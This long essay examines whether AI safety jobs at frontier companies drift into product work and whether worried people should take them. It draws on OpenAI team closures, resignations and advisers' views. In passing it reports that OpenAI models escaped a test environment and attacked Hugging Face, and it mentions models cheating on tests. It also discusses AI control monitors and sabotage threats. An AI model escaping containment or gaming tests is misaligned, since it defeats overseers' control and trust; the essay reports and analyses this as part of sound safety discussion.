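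If Dana can't tell whether an advertised job is the useful one or the mislabeled one, she can compare the expected loss from each mistake. Let p be the chance that the label is wrong. The expected loss is 3.5p if she takes the job and 4(1 − p) if she refuses it. These are equal when p is about 0.53, so on these numbers she should take the job unless the label is more likely wrong than right. If the nonprofit would have nobody else to hire, she should refuse the company job even if its label is right, because she would add 7 there and 10 at the nonprofit. If the label were false, believing it would lose 10.5.

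Dana can find out some of this before she decides. 80,000 Hours suggests asking an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you. The nonprofit has every reason to tell her if it has no second choice. The company may be less forthcoming about what an "AI safety engineer" does, but she could ask the last person who held the job.

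## How a safety job can turn into product work

Dana's job title was misleading from the start. A title can also be accurate when someone applies and wrong two years later, because companies change people's duties, cut budgets and close teams. The evidence is much better for the later stages than for the earlier ones, because journalists write about teams that close and hardly anyone writes about job interviews.

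### The advertisement

Some job advertisements could describe either work on catastrophic risk or reliability work. A TechCrunch story from February 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes an OpenAI posting for researchers who will help AI "robustly follow human intent", including in "adversarial or high-stakes" situations. That could mean studying how a future system might deceive its operators, or making a bank's chatbot follow the bank's instructions. Nothing in the posting is false, but an applicant has to ask which kind of work the job involves.

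Frontier AI companies now advertise mostly for other kinds of work. Denain and Hutcheson reviewed the companies' open roles in early March 2026 for the research group Epoch AI (*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, 2026).

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
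| Helping customers adopt AI (part of the above), March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Research at AI companies includes capability work. Anthropic, for example, was hiring for a team that builds realistic environments for training AI agents on long tasks.

Denain and Hutcheson didn't count safety roles separately, so their figures can't show whether safety hiring grew or shrank. If a company adds 200 sales jobs, the safety share of its openings falls even if the number of safety openings stays the same. They also warn that one listing may lead to ten hires or none. The figures do show that if an applicant fails to get a safety job at one of these companies, most of its other openings have little to do with research.

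### Hiring and placement

That matters because companies sometimes point applicants toward those other openings. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that people who applied for jobs aimed at catastrophic risk try out for different roles. It mentions this in a one-sentence aside, without naming a company or saying how many people reported it. The report is plausible, since recruiters often do this with good candidates, but it is hearsay and doesn't show how common the practice is.

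An applicant may knowingly accept a sales engineering job because she expects to move to the safety team later. She hasn't been misled by a safety label, but if she never moves, the loss to safety work is the same as if she had been.

A successful applicant may also not know which kind of safety work she will do. In late 2023 OpenAI replaced its trust and safety division with three teams, according to Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems worked on releasing current models safely, Preparedness assessed the dangers of new ones, and Superalignment worked on future systems more intelligent than people. Someone on any of these teams could truthfully say "I work on safety at OpenAI", but Safety Systems was much closer to the product. There is no good public evidence on how often companies hire someone for one kind of safety team and put them on another.

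### Changed duties

The publicly known cases of safety staff being given different duties involve managers. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, set up OpenAI's Preparedness team to test models for catastrophic risks before release. In July 2024 the company moved him to a different research role, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. He reportedly went to work on AI reasoning, which is mainly capability work. This is probably the clearest known example of a company moving someone from work on catastrophic risk to work on capabilities, but he was only one executive, he knew what the new job was, and other people took over his team.

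OpenAI hired a later head of Preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic in February 2026, and about five months later he too moved to another job, studying the implications of AI that improves itself, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). His new job was narrower but still concerned catastrophic risk.

A manager might ask a safety engineer to spend a month on a product launch, and then another month. This may well be the most common way for a safety job to turn into product work, but it would leave no public trace, and there are no figures on it.

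### The Superalignment team

A team can also keep its purpose but lose the resources to pursue it. The best-documented case is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company announced in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, led it with Jan Leike. The team was supposed to find ways to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined, which OpenAI said nobody yet knew how to do. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Researchers need a lot of compute, or computing power, to train and test large models.

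Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work and reported that it never got close to that share. The team received a much smaller amount from the regular budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

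The promise was so vague that it is hard to say when OpenAI broke it. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% in each of the first three years and the rest in the fourth. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that the team actually got around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. That falls far short of the first two schedules but would roughly fit the third. On the most generous reading, OpenAI was still on schedule when it closed the team in May 2024, with more than three years of the promise left.

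In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a system smarter than they are. But one source told Kahn that the shortage of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled and Altman returned within days. Sutskever lost his board seat and never came back to work. Five sources said the team's problems got worse after this, because nobody else on it had enough influence to argue for its budget. On their account, people joined a team with a powerful sponsor and lost him a few months later in a dispute they had no part in. Another source said the problems had been there from the beginning, which would mean the job never matched what OpenAI had announced.

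Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the team's work would become part of OpenAI's broader research. Fortune (2024) reported in August that more safety researchers had left over the summer, including Collin Burns and the cofounder John Schulman.

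Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike publicly. They thanked him, wrote that safety work had to keep improving, and emphasized testing the models then in development over theorizing about much more powerful ones. They wanted "harmony of safety and capabilities". In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes saw a case for moving the researchers into the main research organization, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that safety would get enough priority there.

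The evidence that the team lacked computing power is strong, since Leike said so under his own name and all of Kahn's sources agreed on the main point. There is much less evidence that its members ended up in product work, because nobody has published what the 25 did next. Some may have continued with similar research under another manager. Leike went to Anthropic, so he stayed in the field.

### Mission Alignment and the reorganizations of 2026

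OpenAI closed another team, AGI Readiness, in October 2024. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Miles Brundage, the senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned at the same time after more than six years at the company, according to The Obsolete Newsletter. He said some of the team's work would pass to OpenAI's new chief economist but didn't say where the other staff would go, Fortune (2024) reported.

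OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of making sure that AGI benefits everyone. The team was not a successor to Superalignment, although its name suggests it was. A spokesperson described it as a support unit that explained the mission to employees and the public, according to dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world*. OpenAI closed the team in early 2026, and Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* broke the news that February. The company moved the seven employees to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist". It told TechCrunch that the change was a routine reorganization and that the staff were doing similar work elsewhere.

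The word "alignment" confused people who wrote about the closure. One version of TechCrunch's story called Achiam the former head of the Alignment team, which is a separate group of technical researchers. Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026), a blog post, counted Mission Alignment as the second alignment team OpenAI had eliminated. If the team mostly did communications, closing it took little away from work on reducing catastrophic risk, and an applicant who joined it to do technical research would have joined the wrong team.

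In July, WIRED reported that OpenAI's safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, previously vice president of research and head of alignment, as vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained in a memo that "the demands on safety continue to increase" because the company was training and releasing models faster. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, pointed out that OpenAI had now put its safety organization under a research leader twice in less than two years.

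According to the *Financial Times*, OpenAI then disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied this on August 18. It told The Next Web that the team still existed, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, different people are responsible for different dangers.

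Placing safety specialists on product teams could help or hurt safety. Specialists who sit with the engineers may catch problems earlier, and a central team's warnings are easy to ignore. But someone who reports to the people shipping a product may find it harder to object to its release, and nobody is clearly responsible for overall safety. An organization chart doesn't show which will happen, so it is more useful to look at what the company does when safety conflicts with a release.

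### Cases where safety work gained ground

OpenAI faced such a conflict within weeks. In July its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In early August the company slowed development of its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached what OpenAI calls a critical threshold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, also reported new security protocols. OpenAI hasn't said who decided to slow development, so we can't know whether safety staff forced it. Still, a company that had turned all its safety jobs into product work probably wouldn't have slowed down.

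Glaese's promotion can also count as a gain, because the head of alignment now has authority over more of the company. In September Altman publicly promised independent evaluators lasting access to OpenAI, similar to an employee's. This would give safety researchers allies whom the company can't reassign. Safety policies have also spread between companies. 80,000 Hours thinks that Anthropic's 2023 "responsible scaling policy", which set out precautions to take as models become more dangerous, influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies.

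All of this is evidence about authority, not staff numbers. None of the three companies publishes a yearly count of its safety staff, so a team that quietly doubles gets much less attention than one that closes.

### What departing staff have said

Few people who give reasons for resigning say that their safety job turned into something else. Leike comes closest, but his complaint was about resources and priorities. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust" in its leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly. He could have reached that judgment about the company even if his own duties had stayed the same.

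Mrinank Sharma, a safety leader at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. Intelligibberish puts his departure in a timeline with those from OpenAI, as if they were one story. According to Future Humanism, a blog, his resignation letter was philosophical, and in it he warned that institutional pressures override safety values. If such pressure is common, it could well change people's jobs. But the warning is general, and it isn't an allegation that Anthropic put Sharma on product work or took away his team's resources.

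Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI the same week, objected to the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT because users confide their medical fears and relationship problems to it. Her essay was about what the product might do to its users and did not involve a safety label.

The most widely read resignation of 2026 was also from a job outside safety. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and warned people not to "underestimate the power of this technology", in posts that Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) said 100 million people had seen. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that he had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. Pre-training is capability work, and nobody had labeled his job as safety.

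Three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired at the start of October have given the most detailed account. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's safety committees that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak up or work with outside experts. OpenAI replied that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The three deny acting outside their jobs and say the rules for working with outsiders were still being written during the Hugging Face investigation.

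On balance, their letter is evidence against drift into product work. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni studied whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and both worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Jasmine Wang helped lead a program on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They were proud of this work and said OpenAI had encouraged open disagreement until the week it fired them. They accuse OpenAI of making real safety jobs harder to do.

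Other departures come with no explanation. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI had lost Heidecke, Achiam, its head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. These departures show turnover but not its cause, since people also leave for money, rest or a better job.

Resignation letters are a poor sample, because people whose work has slowly become product work don't write them if they have come to like it or can't afford to leave.

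### Why people stay in a changed job

Part of the pay at a frontier AI company usually comes as shares that an employee receives in installments over several years. If she leaves early, she loses the shares she has not yet received. The prospect of losing them can keep her in a job she would not have accepted if it had been labeled accurately.

Dana, for instance, valued the nonprofit's offer at $350,000 a year, so the company's $300,000 wouldn't have drawn her to ordinary product work. Suppose the company had hired her for real safety work, and $40,000 of her $300,000 was a yearly installment of shares. Two years later, the shares have tripled and her duties have turned into product work. Her pay is now $260,000 plus $120,000 in shares, or $380,000. That is more than $350,000, so she stays, although she would have left at the original share price.

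Colleagues can have a similar effect. If Dana asks them whether her new duties still matter for safety, most will probably say yes and mean it. 80,000 Hours points out that employees are selected for believing in the company's decisions, so even honest answers give a biased picture. It doesn't expect anyone to reverse their views completely, because the leading companies take the risks at least somewhat seriously. Colleagues may also have good arguments, and Dana might be right to change her mind.

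Until May 2024, OpenAI could also threaten to take back shares that people had already earned. Departing employees had to sign an agreement not to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. They would lose their vested equity if they refused, and could lose it if they signed and then spoke out. After Vox revealed the terms, Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

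The threat may still have silenced people. Kahn's sources on Superalignment stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. Anyone who left OpenAI before then because a safety job had turned into product work had a strong financial reason to keep quiet about it, so the lack of such accounts from those years is less reassuring than it seems.

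## Should safety-motivated people take safety jobs at frontier AI companies?

Even an accurately labeled safety job can be the wrong choice for someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe, because the employer is building the systems that she thinks could cause one. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), took such a job at Anthropic in November 2025 despite sharing this concern. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that the technology such companies are building destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. He thinks that Anthropic might play an important part in that, and that no company has an adequate plan to prevent it.

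Joe Rogero, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has similar fears but draws the opposite conclusion. Silicon Forward's *Why Joe Rogero Says No to Frontier AI Labs* (2025) quotes what he tells people who ask whether to work at one of these companies: "My answer is always 'No.'" Since the two men agree about much of the danger, they mostly dispute how one more worried employee would affect it.

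### The case for taking the job

The argument for joining has four premises.

1. The most capable models, and the computing power to study them, are inside the companies.
2. Some work that reduces risk can be done only there.
3. Safety-minded staff can affect what the company does.
4. The good they do exceeds the help they give the company.

The claim about models and computing power is largely true. Rogero himself credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with landmark alignment research. But researchers can sometimes get access without being employees. If OpenAI keeps its promise of lasting access for independent evaluators, this reason for joining will weaken.

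Outsiders also produce ideas that companies use. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that the most useful outside research for his company had probably been the work on AI control by Redwood Research, a nonprofit. AI control means limiting the harm a misaligned model can do. Redwood distinguished between trusted models and more capable untrusted ones, and showed how to compare ways of monitoring the untrusted ones. Shah expects Google DeepMind to rely on arguments of this type in the medium term to show that misalignment won't make its internal use of Gemini dangerous.

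Getting such an idea into a product is much harder from outside. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies what happens inside models, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the people who decide what goes into a model care about four things: whether a technique solves a problem they have, what side effects it has, what it costs to run, and how hard it is to install. Academic papers often neglect the side effects. For example, if users send 100 million harmless requests a day, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of them will interrupt a million requests a day.

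Nanda illustrated how hard a safety technique can be to install by imagining that researchers had found the concept "be ethical" inside Gemini and wanted to turn it up. This would take very little extra computation, but engineers would have to change highly optimized code that many other teams depend on, and those teams would have to check that nothing of theirs had broken. A separate filter that only reads the model's output is much easier to add. Shah made a similar point about changes to the model itself. It has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from speed to the number of languages it supports, and a change meant to improve safety can interfere with any of the others.

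Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of Open Philanthropy who now advises Anthropic on preparing for advanced AI, described three ways a competitive company can reduce risk (80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, 2025). It can make safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy. It can attract good staff by being responsible, so that rivals have to become more responsible to keep up. And it can tell the world what its models do. One of his examples is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make jailbreaks much harder. It took a good deal of effort to get the filters to work, and more to make them cheap.

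Some work can only be done inside companies but may not reduce risk much. Carlsmith was hired to help write the document that describes how Claude, Anthropic's model, should behave, and Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith* lists this as his current work. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new version, which it calls a constitution and uses in training. Outsiders can comment on it but can't decide what it says. Carlsmith himself raised the main objection, that most of the danger probably comes from AI systems that disobey such a document, and that it is easy enough to write "do not take over the world" in one. He answered that a system might also do great harm while following its instructions exactly, and he expects the document to matter for other risks, such as misuse by people who want power.

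### Whether safety staff can change what a company does

Nanda now thinks he was badly wrong to assume that a safety team would have little influence. Hardly anyone at a large company has the job of looking for good ideas that everyone else has missed, so many useful safety measures haven't been taken even though no one would object to them. He had assumed that the company would already be pursuing any idea that made money and wouldn't allow any that didn't.

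He described the role of a trusted technical adviser, who knows the subject, finds out who makes the decisions, and says plainly when a supposed danger is only scaremongering. He thinks Shah has steered Google DeepMind toward safer choices largely by playing this role. Most people on a safety team never play it, and instead build and test techniques that a few senior colleagues then argue for.

Google DeepMind has had a safety team for many years. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research considered a much worse case, in which only ten people at a careless company worry about misalignment. They have no power to give orders, so they have to make it easier for the company to let them work than to fire them. Anything they install must therefore use few resources and not slow down other people's work. Shlegeris thought ten thoughtful people could still substantially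 reduce the risk from the company.

Commenters on the post disagreed about how much computing power the ten would get. One who had discussed the idea with Shlegeris started from 1%, their share of about 1,000 researchers, and argued for raising the estimate to 3% because some of their requests would be reasonable on other grounds too. Shah also started from 1% but thought 0.3% more likely, since the company would expect more benefit from its other researchers. Another commenter pointed out that 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team and never delivered.

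Shah thought the ten could do useful research even with 0.3%. His main objection was that almost every useful safety measure disrupts someone else's work. He made a partial exception for checking records of the company's own AI use after the fact. He also doubted that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would accomplish much at such a company.

Events in 2026 support both sides. OpenAI slowed work on a dangerous model in August but fired three safety researchers in October. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, he wrote that its safety team constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). He also wrote that he had achieved what he had hoped to there and was proud of it, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*, so a person can apparently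 get a lot done despite that kind of pressure.

Rogero can't see how anyone who joins now could slow the development of superhuman AI from inside. He argues that the most reckless company sets the pace, and that many of the safety-minded people who tried to steer OpenAI have left. He is probably right about the pace, but Nanda and Shlegeris mostly have smaller decisions in mind, such as whether anyone monitors the company's own use of its models. Safety staff plausibly influence many of these smaller decisions but few of the large ones.

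### Whether the good outweighs the help

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He feels worse when he imagines the current AI industry without it, but admits that the comparison is tricky because one also has to imagine what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He distrusts any hope that depends on the company doing the right thing when that would cripple its business.

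He doesn't think the question has to be settled before someone takes a job. By default, a new employee strengthens whatever the company is already doing, good or bad, but her own work can have the opposite effect. Suppose a company does 1,000 units of harm, and each employee adds one by helping it run. A safety researcher whose project prevents three units still does two units of net good. These numbers are invented, and it is hard to know whether the project prevents three units or none.

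Many people object that joining an AI race is like littering, in that everyone would be better off if nobody did it. Karnofsky agrees that this would be a good argument if the companies all wished they could slow down, but he thinks too many of them don't. He expects Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it withdrew. He thinks that even if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly and the world would be worse off overall. Wiblin, who was interviewing him, suggested that withdrawal might have worked around 2019, when the leaders of the few serious companies were more worried. Karnofsky thought it would have slowed AI more then, but still only moderately, and that the extra time would have been less useful.

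This is a forecast, based largely on Karnofsky's knowledge of the people involved, and it seems to conflict with his view that Anthropic can put effort into safety partly because doing so attracts many of its best people. If they are that valuable, their departure would badly hurt at least one leading company. The two claims can both be true if rivals would carry on at nearly the same speed. Karnofsky is also married to Anthropic's president, and he told listeners not to simply trust people who work at AI companies, himself included.

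### The case against

Critics of joining also rely on four premises.

1. Most company safety work enables or excuses further scaling, meaning the training of ever more capable models.
2. It misses the hardest problems.
3. Safety staff lend the company credibility.
4. Working there changes their judgment.

Rogero says that safety research at these companies will help with capabilities even if no one forces safety researchers to work on them. RLHF, for example, made chatbots marketable, and plans to have AI systems supervise other AI systems depend on building systems as good as human researchers. Companies can even train models to score higher on tests of dangerous abilities. The premise has some support, since about half the safety papers that Delaney and colleagues counted were on topics with clear commercial benefits.

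Nanda sees the overlap as the way to get safety measures adopted. A company that sells coding assistants wants to catch models cheating on tests, so it may pay for a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. The safety team can then extend the monitor to look for more dangerous behavior, which is far easier than persuading busy engineers to install something new. Carlsmith also thinks parts of the safety community have worried too much about accidentally making AI more capable, though he sees arguments on both sides.

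Whether safety work *excuses* scaling depends on what the company would do without it. Google DeepMind's safety framework sets thresholds at which the company should have protections ready. When Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an early warning for its ability to help with cyberattacks, staff had a reason to develop protections before they were urgently needed. Those protections also make it easier to release the next model. They reduce risk if the company would otherwise have released that model unprotected, but they may hasten a dangerous release if it would otherwise have waited. OpenAI's slowdown in August shows that a company will sometimes wait, but it lasted only about two weeks, so a company without good protections might not hold a model back for long.

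### Problems that company research may miss

Rogero thinks that no company has a workable approach to aligning systems smarter than people, and that one more researcher won't change this before such systems exist. Carlsmith nearly agrees with the first point. He says the best plan he knows of is either to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem for us, under commercial pressure and with little time to check their work.

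Shah is more optimistic. He finds catastrophic misalignment plausible enough to work on full-time, but has seen no argument that convinces him to expect it by default. Companies train models on tasks that last a week at most, so he expects the models to learn to pursue short-term rewards rather than plan for years to gain power. He also thinks researchers can already practice on many of the problems that more capable systems will pose. This disagreement is about facts, but there might be no decisive evidence until the dangerous systems exist.

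Even if Rogero's objection is right, it also applies to many jobs outside the companies. He recommends policy work above all and hopes for a global halt to developing superhuman AI. For people who want to use their machine learning skills, he also suggests places such as Redwood Research and METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities. Like company safety teams, these organizations mostly study and contain current kinds of models. His objection is therefore a stronger reason to choose policy over a company than to choose METR over a company.

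Remmelt Ellen argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that engineers in other industries make a machine safe by first limiting what it is for, where people may use it, and who may operate it, whereas AI companies want one system that everyone can use for everything. Ellen thinks safety staff can't keep up with such a system, so their jobs become nearly ceremonial. He would support safety staff who narrowed what the systems may be used for, but he doesn't expect the companies' leaders to allow it.

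One person replied to Ellen that even a ceremonial job has some uses. Capability researchers may take the danger more seriously if they have lunch every day with someone worried about it, and an employee can leave a record of warnings that investigators could use after an accident. These benefits seem real but too small to justify giving up a good job elsewhere.

### Lending the company credibility

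Ellen also argues that companies use alignment research to look careful, which can help them avoid strict rules and recruit idealistic engineers. On this view, a safety researcher may do harm even if her research is excellent, because lawmakers and job applicants will trust the company more than they should.

Carlsmith accepts that joining Anthropic signals some approval of the company, since he would be less comfortable joining certain competitors. He tried to limit that signal by saying what he doesn't approve of. He thinks a wiser world would not yet let any current company, including Anthropic, try to build superintelligence. He also thinks Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would. One reader called the essay a full justification for *not* working there. Another thought Carlsmith had weighed the same considerations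 differently.

The essay is unusually frank, but it is long, and many people will learn only that someone well known for worrying about AI has joined Anthropic. Researchers could measure how much this matters by asking lawmakers or job applicants whether they trust a company more after learning who works on safety there. Nobody seems to have run such a survey, so the size of the effect is guesswork.

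Employees can also use their credibility to criticize the company. Sharma's resignation made international news because he had worked at Anthropic, and the safety researchers OpenAI fired in October could describe its practices from recent experience. Ellen thinks safety staff would do net good if some of them were actually willing to blow the whistle.

Rogero doubts that many employees will get a useful chance to blow the whistle. Companies may show the most alarming information only to senior people, and will probably keep a known whistleblower away from it afterward. There may also be no single event that convinces the public, so an employee could keep waiting for better evidence until it is too late. These are good reasons not to take a junior job mainly to sound the alarm. They apply less to someone who takes the job for the work itself and is prepared to speak out if necessary.

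### How the job may change someone's judgment

Carlsmith took several precautions. He had already published his main views on AI, so other people can see whether they change. He plans to stay in touch with people who think differently, and to live in a way that would let him leave comfortably. Before joining, he agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval to publish writing about his work there, but not his other writing, provided he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. If he can't write as much as he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

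He decided to accept shares in the company for now and keep thinking about it, although they are an obvious source of bias. Readers had urged him to refuse them, because someone who helps decide how the company's models behave shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by calling for caution. His reasons for accepting them included being able to donate the money, his own security and his family. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion said that his own shares barely affected his judgment, and that his colleagues and his stable, high-status job probably affected it more. Another reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them.

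People who join an AI company can change their minds for good reasons. Carlsmith refused to promise that he would never move closer to his colleagues' views, since they may know things he doesn't. To find out how much the job itself changes people's views, researchers would have to survey people before they join and again two years later, and do the same with equally worried people who went elsewhere. Without such a study, comparing insiders with outsiders proves little, because optimists are more likely to apply in the first place.

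Some people are more prone to this than others. Nanda can hold views his colleagues don't share, but it takes active effort. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours emphasizes that peers influence people, and that people need to keep questioning their own motives (The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*).

### Why a company would pay for research on existential risk

In an online discussion of safetywashing, one commenter argued that researchers who work on existential risk needn't worry much about it, because most people find talk of human extinction strange. A company that only wanted goodwill could buy more of it per dollar with other projects, so one that funds research on extinction probably has a better reason.

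Another commenter replied that many good machine learning researchers take extinction seriously, and the companies want to hire them. Research on existential risk may help companies recruit even if it does little to please the public. Karnofsky unintentionally supports this reply when he says that many of Anthropic's best people are there because of its safety work.

Safety research could pay for itself by helping a company recruit. Suppose, for illustration, that a company spends $50 million a year on 50 safety researchers. If its reputation for safety lets it hire other engineers for $200,000 a year less than they would otherwise demand, the savings cover the research once 250 of them have joined. As Besley and Ghatak's model implies, this works only if the engineers believe in the mission. Even without lower salaries, the research could be worth the cost if it attracts people who would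 otherwise never have applied.

So a company's funding of this research is weak evidence about its motives, and how it acts when safety becomes expensive is better evidence. A company interested only in recruiting would want impressive papers but would rarely delay a product over safety concerns. Carlsmith believes that Anthropic once held back from advancing the frontier even though this hurt the company, which is evidence of sincerity, although it has since abandoned that restraint.

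An applicant may not need to know why a company funds safety research. A good method for detecting a deceptive model is just as useful if the company funded it to attract staff. The motive matters more for how long the work will last, since a company that funds research to impress recruits may stop when recruits no longer care about it or when the company has all the staff it needs.

### How the answer depends on the role

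The answer depends heavily on the job. Information security work has to happen inside the company. If thieves copy a model, they can remove its safeguards, and the company can no longer slow down or control its use. Karnofsky increasingly thinks it may be even more important to prevent sabotage, such as someone secretly training a model to be loyal to one person. One mundane security measure is Anthropic's limit on how fast data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal something as large as a model. A company would pay for some security anyway to protect its business, but the work adds little to what models can do, so much of Rogero's case against safety research doesn't apply to it.

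The value of doing alignment research at a frontier company depends largely on whether the project needs the company's models and whether other companies will be able to use the results. A researcher who wants to study the theory of future systems may have more freedom at a university or nonprofit. Rogero also warns that a binding agreement could stop someone from taking an important discovery to another employer. An applicant can look up what the team has published in the past year and ask what happened to the projects it didn't publish.

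Policy staff have a different problem, because someone who wants strict limits on AI companies can usually argue for them more freely if she doesn't work for one. According to Karnofsky, politicians listen to companies partly because they want to know how a rule would affect business, while nonprofits have the advantage of seeming neutral. He declined to judge whether Anthropic campaigns hard enough for regulation, but thinks endorsing a licensing system for AI would have hurt the company's credibility without producing such a system. Carlsmith suspects he would push harder for regulation than Anthropic does.

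Product safety is the hardest role to assess from its title. Nanda values work on present-day problems when it builds tools and habits that will help with later ones. A monitor that stops an agent from deleting a customer's files might one day stop a model from copying itself to another computer. It is harder to see how Dana's work on the banks' instructions would help with later problems, though she could ask whether the company's safety researchers use anything her team builds.

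### How it depends on the company and the person

Shlegeris usually advises people who worry about misalignment not to leave a company that has very few such staff, though it depends on their skills. He thinks one more such person adds much less at Anthropic, because so many people there would already try to put reasonable safety measures in place. Anthropic might still be a good place to do research that other companies can use.

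Out of ten talented people who care about safety, Karnofsky would send eight or nine to the most responsible company they can find. He thinks they will probably do better work among colleagues who share their aims, and that responsible companies would lose their advantage in hiring if the best people went to the worst companies. He has also noticed that when safety staff quit, companies tend to move capability researchers into safety, so a person who takes a safety job at a careless company may only be letting it keep those researchers on capabilities. His impression is that people who chose a company that "needs me more" have mostly been disappointed.

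The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. If four careless companies should each have ten such people, that takes 40 people, or 10 to 20 percent of a pool of 200 to 400. A pool of that size is possible in a field with well over 1,000 workers, though many of them would be unsuited to the job. Karnofsky's rule also concentrates safety staff at one company, which in practice may be his own employer. Carlsmith writes that if Anthropic absorbs too much of the field, people may start to think alike, hesitate to criticize the company, and all be in the wrong place if it fails. He decided to join anyway because he thought his particular work would be more valuable there than anywhere else.

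Nanda thinks the people who might do well at the less careful companies are those who can get things done in an organization, find their own opportunities, disagree with colleagues about important matters without finding it a daily strain, and keep their own opinions when everyone around them thinks otherwise. He advises people who are no better than he is at keeping their own opinions to avoid these companies.

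Established safety teams at AI companies often need engineers. Shah says his team has plenty of ideas and wants people who will carry out the obvious ones, rather than look for a perfect solution and write a paper about it. An engineer who is good with large, complicated software may therefore be more useful there than a gifted theorist. But some people would give up their main advantage by joining a company, such as an independent evaluator whom lawmakers trust. Karnofsky had much less to lose. He chose Anthropic partly because, given his marriage, nobody would have seen him as neutral at a nonprofit anyway.

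## What career advisers recommend, and what a job listing implies

Few applicants can ask Carlsmith or Nanda about a particular job. Many turn to 80,000 Hours, which publishes career guides, gives free one-to-one advice and runs a job board. Its guide to frontier AI companies explains at length how working at one might do harm. The job board, which has drawn most of the criticism, lists the same companies' vacancies with a line or two of caution.

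### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours first published its guide in June 2023. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote that version, emphasized how much people can learn at fast-growing companies with excellent reputations. In February 2024 he still thought that a job at such a company, even outside safety, could be the best next step for some readers.

In May 2024, the month OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, 80,000 Hours decided to revise the guide because the past year's events had made it more worried about such jobs. It also wanted to explain why it still thought some people should take them. The new version, published in August, gave the recommendation "it's complicated".

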